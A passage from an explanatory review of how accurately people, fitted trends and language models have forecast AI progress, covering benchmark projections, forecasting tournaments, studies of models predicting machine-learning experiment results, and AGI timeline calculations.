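where *x* is the date and *z* is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The researchers fitted this line only to models that no earlier model had outscored, because they wanted to predict the best models rather than average ones. The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score *y*, the share of tasks solved:

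*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*))).

This curve is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. Equal rises in the rating multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If one rise takes a model from a 20% chance of success to 50%, a second equal rise takes it to 80%, and a third takes it only to 94%.

The researchers backtested the method on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group by fitting the method to all the groups before it. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from dates. Using a summary of each model's other benchmark scores instead of the Elo rating reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence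 about accuracy ten months ahead.

The main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which an agent has to change a program's code so that it passes hidden tests. Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for simple agents, which had two command shells and a file editor, and another for the best agents anyone had built. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems as a simple agent and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The researchers forecast scores of 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best agents in January 2026.

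The best published score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the higher forecast was 6 points too high, which is within the method's typical error. The best models had passed 87% by mid-April 2026, about three months later than forecast, according to developers' self-reported scores listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

The forecast for simple agents was much further off. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, another collection of scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% in February 2026 with mini-SWE-agent, 24 points above the forecast. SWE-bench's developers describe mini-SWE-agent as a simple loop with a command shell and no other tools. Pimpale and colleagues used a different program, and collections of scores can contain mistakes, but these problems probably don't explain such a large miss. The researchers had expected good scaffolding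 to add 33 points, and it added about 3. Newer models had presumably learned in training to do much of what scaffolds used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from before the spread of models trained to reason at length.

One forecast was that simple agents would reach 90% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026.

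By then, however, a high score was no longer clear evidence of programming skill. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark. It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all of those tests would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

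Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doubts that faulty problems held scores down at 80%. It cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems at 5–10%, and the models it has run have between them solved 87% of the benchmark. OpenAI also complained of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training. A model that scores 97% must have passed most of the tests that OpenAI considers faulty, and it could have done so by remembering the expected solutions. So although the forecast of 87% predicted the published score fairly well, that score is an unreliable measure of ability.

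### The 2022 tournament

People's forecasts several years ahead have been less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved when the institute first scored it. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI advances that later happened.

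| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

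The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all of them. Treating them as independent would make the experts' probability for all four together about 65 times the superforecasters', but the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across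 all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a program that extended the current trend on each question. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the program. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, simple programs did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

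### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been more accurate. The AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The table compares the median answers with the forecasts from Pimpale and colleagues' two-step method.

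| Benchmark | Two-step method, simple agents | Two-step method, best agents | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

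The survey median and the forecast for the best agents were both too high on SWE-bench Verified, by 7 and 6 points, and too low on Cybench, by 20 and 16. Epoch AI suggests that the survey was too low on Cybench because many people didn't extend the existing trend and many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking. But the two-step method did extend the trend, made no assumption about publicity, and missed by nearly as much, so Cybench scores probably just rose faster than the earlier trend implied.

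The two nearly perfect survey forecasts are less impressive than they look. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who responded after that had much less of the rise left to predict. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other models available at the end of the year might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

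The respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. OpenAI rates the risks from its models in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would rise to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to high. All three ratings rose as described. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

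The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI calculates that the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even a forecast of tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

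The respondents also expected the public to worry more about technology than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate overall.

### Mostly too low, with exceptions

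Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the preceding 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the progress leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

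Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

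The largest error may have been about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but checking the proof could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

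The timing of Todd's review somewhat exaggerates the pattern of forecasts being too low. He published it in October 2026, when the forecasts for the end of the year still had two months to run. A forecast of revenue or of a best score proves too low as soon as the real figure passes it, but it can't prove too high until the year ends. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might turn out too high. But the timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

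Some forecasts of AI progress have clearly been too high. They include those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and the timetable of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI begins to automate its own development. Todd cites an estimate by its authors' organisation that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

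The forecasts of capabilities and revenue were therefore mostly too low, but these errors may have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. If progress had slowed to its old rate, the same forecasts would have been too high. Forecasters who have since adopted the faster trend, as Todd did in late 2025, have already corrected for this. Raising their forecasts further to allow for past underestimates makes sense only if they expect progress to speed up again.

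### When AI would match top forecasters

Forecasters have also tried to predict when AI would forecast as well as the best people. The election forecaster Nate Silver guessed it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues contrasted these guesses and fitted a straight line to the best models' scores on ForecastBench, finding an improvement of 0.016 Brier points a year. They projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

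GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, which was 0.020 behind the superforecasters' 0.081. At 0.016 a year, closing that gap would take 1.25 years from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or until May 2026. The published date, November 2026, is six months later because the fitted line doesn't pass through GPT-4.5's score. The line was at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was 0.008 ahead of the trend.

Bastani and colleagues also fitted separate lines to the two kinds of question. These gave June 2026 for questions generated from data series and March 2026 for questions from prediction markets. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, probably because the separate lines follow different models. OpenAI's o3 was best on the data questions and GPT-4.5 on the market questions, whereas the overall line depends on a single model doing well on both.

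In February 2026, Metaculus projected from its own fitted trend that AI would overtake its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027.

AI systems roughly matched both superforecasters and Pros in 2026, but these results don't directly test the projections, which were about a different kind of system.

| Projection | Models used for the trend | Projected date | Closest result in 2026 | Systems behind the result |
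|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all questions | Ordinary models with market prices but no news | November 2026 | No significant difference in July | Scaffolded systems that search for news |
| Superforecasters, data questions | The same | June 2026 | AI level in May | Entries free to use any method |
| Superforecasters, market questions | The same | March 2026 | Cassi's system slightly ahead in July | Scaffolded system that searches for news |
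| Metaculus Pros | Ordinary models with one standard prompt | Mid-2027 | No significant difference in spring or summer | Team of the ten best bots |

Between January and July 2026, scaffolded systems on ForecastBench closed most of a 0.017 gap, while the linear trend for ordinary models implied an improvement of only 0.008. Better research and more models working together can raise a system's accuracy faster than new models alone.

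The projection's accuracy for ordinary models is less clear. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models are six months behind specialised systems. If so, and if specialised systems reached parity in July, ordinary models would reach it around January 2027, only two months after the projected date. That estimate is rough, and a chatbot that can search the web also has an advantage over the models on which the projection was based.

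A similar adjustment roughly accounts for the difference at Metaculus, which considers a good scaffold to be worth nine months. Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026. The bot team was nearly level with the Pros a few months before that, in the tournament that ended in April, but it also gained from combining ten bots' forecasts.

Metaculus's projection that ordinary models will match the Pros by June 2027 may be too early. The gap was 16 points in May 2026, so models would have to gain about 1.2 points a month to close it by then. When Metaculus estimates the value of scaffolds, it uses a rate of 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in 18 months, in November 2027. Metaculus must have estimated the two rates from different models or periods.

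People expected a later date than the fitted line gave. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2033. The institute called the superforecasters the most "bullish" of the three groups. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works, not because they thought AI would forecast better. They cited the old human scores, the many data-heavy questions, and the large number of AI entries. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

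This last worry is reasonable. If 20 systems were each one standard error worse than the superforecasters, and their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would appear better. The true chance is lower because systems that answer the same questions tend to err in the same direction.

Other superforecasters thought the test would be difficult, and one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment noted that superforecasters were still far ahead on market questions, but Cassi's system had passed them on those questions by July. The overall result that month was a statistical tie, so the event the panel was asked about had not clearly happened. Even so, the experts' and the public's median forecasts look several years too late.

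### Why a straight line can fail

A straight-line forecast of a score eventually fails because the score has a limit. If the ForecastBench trend continued past November 2026, the Brier score would reach zero near the end of 2031, which would require perfect foresight on every question. Progress must slow before then, and nobody knows the best possible score. Pimpale and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling the forecaster has to choose. They assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified. If correct solutions to some problems fail the tests, a curve that rises towards 100% will overestimate scores near the top.

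Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, on such curves, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a 2-point gain and expects another 2 points will make a forecast that is far too low. Near the top of the scale, the same reasoning gives forecasts that are too high, because a model that has just risen from 50% to 80% can't gain another 30 points.

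Tests also change while forecasts are running. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because some problems didn't run reliably on their computers. A model that solves 80% of 477 problems would score 76% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. Elo ratings depend on which other models are compared, so a rating forecast now may mean something different next year. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, which left the AI Digest's question about it without an answer. The superforecasters' adjusted score on ForecastBench rose from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026. Comparing new models with the old score would put the date when they match the superforecasters about four months too late.

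New training methods can change the rate of progress. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through more training on text. Developers then began training models to reason at length before answering, and simple agents did far better than the curves predicted. A longer record doesn't solve this problem, because a line fitted to both periods averages the old rate with the new one.

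The published intervals do not fully cover these risks. Pimpale and colleagues calculated theirs by refitting the method to 10,000 random resamples of their data. The intervals therefore reflect how much the forecast depends on the particular models in the data, but not the chance that future models follow a different trend. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed the baseline by the end of 2025, within the first five months of that interval.

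## Language models that predict the results of AI research

The forecasts of AI progress described so far mostly concern benchmark scores months or years ahead. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether language models can predict the result of a single AI experiment. A model that could tell which ideas will work would save laboratories time and computing power, because most ideas fail and researchers usually find out by trying them.

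### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asked which method would win on more benchmarks. They took the methods and results from conference papers, and compared two methods only if the same paper had tested both on at least three benchmarks. After dropping ties, they had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

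The system is a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to name the winner, with a program that finds and summarises earlier papers. On 600 of the test pairs, summaries of whole papers raised GPT-4.1's score without fine-tuning from 42% to 53%, while abstracts alone lowered it to 39%. Fine-tuning helped much more, raising the score on the full test set from about 52% to 77%. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering gave only 48%, probably because GPT-4.1's reasoning about such pairs was too poor to learn from.

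For these percentages, each model judged every pair of ideas twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the winner both times. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, and one that picked an idea arbitrarily but chose the same one both times would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model that scored 52% under this rule could have some skill.

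For a human comparison, 25 language-processing researchers judged 45 of the test pairs. Five people with a background in the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even the best person on each topic, picked after the results were known, got only 60% right. The system's lead of seven pairs is about 1.5 standard errors if the two sides' errors were independent, so it could be luck. The paper calls these pairs a "challenging" subset, and the system did worse on them than on the full test set.

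### One comparison from start to finish

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on the same kind of task. One of their examples uses CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that people labelled, sometimes wrongly. The goal is to train a network on these labels so that it still classifies new photographs correctly.

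Idea A trains two networks together. In each batch of photographs, each network selects the ones whose labels best fit its predictions, because those labels are the most likely to be correct. The other network learns only from that selection, so neither keeps reinforcing its own mistakes. Both start with all the photographs and gradually drop more of those whose labels fit poorly.

Idea B is to train one network and correct for how often people mistake each class for another. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a dog. If people label 20% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats, the chance that the label is "cat" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. Training compares the photograph's actual label with this 73% instead of the 90%.

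The model chose idea A, which had the higher score on the public leaderboard. To get credit for the pair, it also had to choose the same method with the order reversed. But its written reasoning was partly wrong. The output described idea A as learning from all the data throughout training and idea B as learning only from clean data, but idea A discards doubtful photographs and idea B uses every one. A right answer is therefore not evidence that the model understood why one method works better.

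Other results also suggest that the written reasoning contributes little. Mule and colleagues' most accurate model gave only an answer. They trained another model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. It learned to repeat the same few sentences before answering, but still scored 72.7%.

### Small models and newer ideas

Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on each benchmark. Most of the benchmarks concerned language. After training, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs under the same two-order rule. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%, and showing it three solved examples did not help. The researchers did not test any people.

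Much of the small model's score could come from preferring newer methods. The descriptions contain no dates, but the techniques in them often reveal roughly how old an idea is. The newer idea won in 55% of the test pairs and the older one in 21%, and in the rest both ideas were from the same year. A rule that always chose the newer idea, and guessed when both were from the same year, would score about 67%, more than GPT-5. The small model scored 84.9% when the newer idea was better and 69.7% when the older one was. Mule and colleagues reply that newer methods do tend to win, so this preference is useful knowledge. It is useful for predicting results on an old leaderboard, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose between two equally new ideas.

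The small models did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. On 705 pairs from 2024 onwards, in fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the trained versions of Qwen3-8B that did best on the main test scored 46% to 49%, about the same as GPT-5's 46%. These scores are still better than guessing. The best version chose the same idea in both orders about 80% of the time, so it was right on roughly 61% of those pairs.

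Mule and colleagues also ran their models on Wen and colleagues' test pairs. Their best score was 67.5%, well above untrained GPT-4.1's score but below the 77% that Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system scored on a slightly different version of the set.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a score instead of making a choice. A model reads a description of a benchmark and how researchers ran it, then predicts how GPT-4 or GPT-4o scored on a scale from 0 to 100. The aim is to help researchers decide which benchmarks are worth building, since one that is far too easy or too hard reveals little.

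The 2,290 descriptions come from published papers, with the benchmark's name and all results removed. GPT-5 had no training for the task, and its predictions of results from 2025 were off by an average of 14.8 points. Guessing the average score every time would have given an average error of 23.0 points. Letting GPT-5 search for related papers reduced its error by less than a point.

GPT-5 ranked parts of the same benchmark by difficulty better than it predicted exact scores. For example, GPT-4o solved 65% of the word puzzles that listeners to a radio programme answer live on air, but only 6% of those they have a week to solve. From descriptions of the two kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 predicted 68% and 14%. These errors were smaller than usual. Its largest errors often came from predicting scores too close to random guessing, or from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps of reasoning.

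In a pilot test, seven PhD students made 20 predictions each. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from always guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same descriptions. The students had two or three minutes per prediction and could not look anything up, so their results are a weak human baseline.

### Predicting how much a change will help

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested current models on experiments that the researchers ran themselves. They used eight past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and started each from a program that would have ranked near the middle. For each contest, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to the program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs,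 making 12 ideas per model per contest and 288 in all.

The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that the set would include many ideas that didn't work. The harmful ideas had to look like sensible proposals and contain no deliberate errors. The model that proposed an idea also wrote the code, and each run could last at most 15 minutes. The researchers excluded 19 ideas, mostly because of failed runs, which left them with 269 measured results.

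Five models then predicted the new score from the contest description, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code. To compare contests, the researchers divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes in that contest. They plotted each model's predictions against the actual changes, fitted a line, and calculated R², which ranges from 0, when the predictions are unrelated to the results, to 1, when every point is on the line. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

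| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope of the line | Average actual change when the model predicts +1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | +0.8σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | +0.7σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | +0.7σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | +0.7σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | +0.6σ |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that a laboratory that ran only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. They calculate this figure as √R², assuming that predictions and results follow a bell curve.

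Every model's slope is below 1. When the actual change was +2σ, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about +1.2σ. They also conclude from this that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score, but a slope below 1 doesn't show that. The largest changes are partly due to luck and to details that nobody could foresee, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would predict less than +2σ for them. That forecaster's slope would equal R². Every model's slope was higher than its R², so its predictions were too large on average. The last column of the table, R² divided by the slope, is the average actual gain when a model predicted a gain of 1σ. For Opus 5.5, it was about 0.8σ.

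Ideas meant to improve the score did so about 67% of the time, and ideas meant to worsen it failed to improve it about 81% of the time. Someone who knew only what each idea was meant to do could therefore predict the direction with up to about 74% accuracy. Opus 5.5 was more accurate than that, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were not. Direction would probably be harder to predict in ordinary research, where every idea is meant to help.

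Accuracy varied a lot between contests. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed contest, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which it expected to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1σ.

The three strongest models predicted better with more reasoning. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The models did not favour their own ideas. Which model wrote the code also made little difference. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 both implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by no more than 0.25σ. The researchers ran each idea in the main test only once, so some of the changes that the models failed to predict may have been random variation. They did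 not compare the models with people.

### Memory, wording and missing failures

A model may have read the results it is supposed to predict. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to date from after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and limited the paper search to earlier work. Mule and colleagues divided their main set by idea instead of by date, and the developer of Qwen3-8B has not published a cutoff. Mule and colleagues argue that memory is an unlikely explanation because the untrained model did badly. However, a model can know that a method became successful and still need training to use that knowledge in this task. Their 52 pairs from 2025 are a better check. The best trained model got 30 of them right and GPT-5 got 25, a difference too small to show which is better.

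Park and colleagues found that GPT-5's built-in web search could find about 70% of the papers containing the answers, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. In September 2025, they also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Without search, its predictions were off by 15.0 points, almost the same as before, so memory probably doesn't explain its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' results were too new to be in any training text. But the Kaggle contests are old and public, so the models' training text probably included discussions of what worked in them.

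The wording of a description can also reveal which method won. Authors usually explain their own method at length and its rivals briefly, and their own method usually wins. Wen and colleagues therefore based their description of each rival method on the paper that first introduced it. Accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer idea was better, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not mislead the system. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might reveal the winner, such as more specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of a feature than the losing one, and 68.5% when it had less. The system therefore seems to use some of these cues but doesn't depend on any one of them. Mule and colleagues reworded the winning ideas and found no significant change in accuracy.

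Park and colleagues' descriptions may subtly hint at the results, because the language model that wrote them had access to the scores, which it needed to find the right result in each paper. People who checked 60 descriptions found no scores in them, but a description could still emphasise what made a task hard because GPT-4o had failed at it. Someone describing a planned benchmark would not yet know the result.

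Published papers also leave out many failures, so a model trained on them sees too few promising ideas that did not work. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, half from researchers and half from an AI system. Experts had spent over 100 hours implementing each one. The system predicted whether each idea would beat a standard method and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the standard method might also do nearly as well, since it would score 60% if 60% of the new ideas failed. Bansal and colleagues avoided the bias toward successes more thoroughly by keeping every completed run, whether or not the idea worked.

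### From ranking experiments to dating a capability

Comparing two ideas is easier than predicting when AI will be able to do something, because a fair comparison leaves out whatever affects both ideas equally. Faster chips, more data and more investment might raise both scores without changing which idea is better, but they can change a date by years. For example, if a capability requires a gain of 60 points on some scale and research adds 10 points a year, it will arrive in six years. It will arrive in three if more investment doubles the yearly gain, and in twelve if a fall in funding halves it. The same idea could be the better one in all three cases.

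A date also depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, whereas all four studies gave the model a finished description. Park and colleagues' task was to predict how a known model would do on a new test. This is almost the reverse of forecasting progress, which requires predicting how unknown future models will do, often on a test that already exists.

Most capabilities need many advances, so a forecaster's errors accumulate. If a forecaster judges each of ten ideas correctly 82% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all ten is only 14%. A failed idea need not stop progress, because researchers can replace it, but it can cause a delay, and predicting a date means predicting how long such delays will last. Ideas can also help separately but not together, and ones that work in a 15-minute run may not work in a training run that takes months. Bansal and colleagues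 leave sequences of ideas and larger tasks to future research.

Tournament questions about AI, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by December, are closer to predicting when AI will gain a capability. None of the four studies measures how accurately AI systems answer them. The overall scores from ForecastBench and Metaculus combine questions on many subjects, so they don't show whether a system that forecasts elections and prices well forecasts AI equally well.

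## Forecasting the date of human-level AI

AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The systems' dates for human-level AI deserve similar trust only if accuracy over months carries over to decades, and if a question about human-level AI resembles the questions on which the systems were scored. Even then, a system's date would only be as good as a top human forecaster's, and nobody knows how good those are. 80,000 Hours cautions in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that top forecasters earned their reputations on near-term events and may do worse on distant, radically new ones.

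### What counts as human-level AI

Many forecasters use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) but define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition in a survey from April and May. A commercial AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

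Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' forecasts make AGI more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The 2050 date is earlier because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century.

The choice of definition can move the forecast date of human-level AI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same definition differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach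 very different conclusions.

Forecasts also depend partly on who decides what counts as AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, one question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of this by 2050, and five AI experts gave 46%. The superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply a little over 40% by 2050, but that question was about a panel agreeing that AGI exists, so the increase is not purely a change of mind.

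### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A separate milestone covers AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost all mental work.

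Their model projects the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Predicting a date also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Nobody can measure that amount, so the researchers extend a trend in something measurable until it reaches a level they consider sufficient.

The forecasts originally relied on task length. The research group METR estimates the longest programming task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that this figure doubled every four months and that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 2,000 takes 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months, which gives a date of autumn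 2029. Kokotajlo's published median was earlier, in mid-2028, presumably because in the full forecasting model the doublings can speed up.

How much they will speed up is disputed and can change the forecast date a great deal. The required task length matters less. Requiring three years instead of one, as Kokotajlo earlier did, would add only about six months to the forecast. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any task length corresponds to an Automated Coder.

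In August 2026 they added two other starting points, company revenue and coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes the programmers at leading AI companies. They prefer the speed-up, and give a simple version of the calculation:

months to go = *T* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)],

where *u* is the present speed-up, *U* is the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide, and *T* is the doubling time in months. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part due to AI, because a speed-up of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *T* = 5. The AI's contribution must grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

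The present speed-up is uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. The table shows the date each value gives if Kokotajlo's other two estimates are unchanged.

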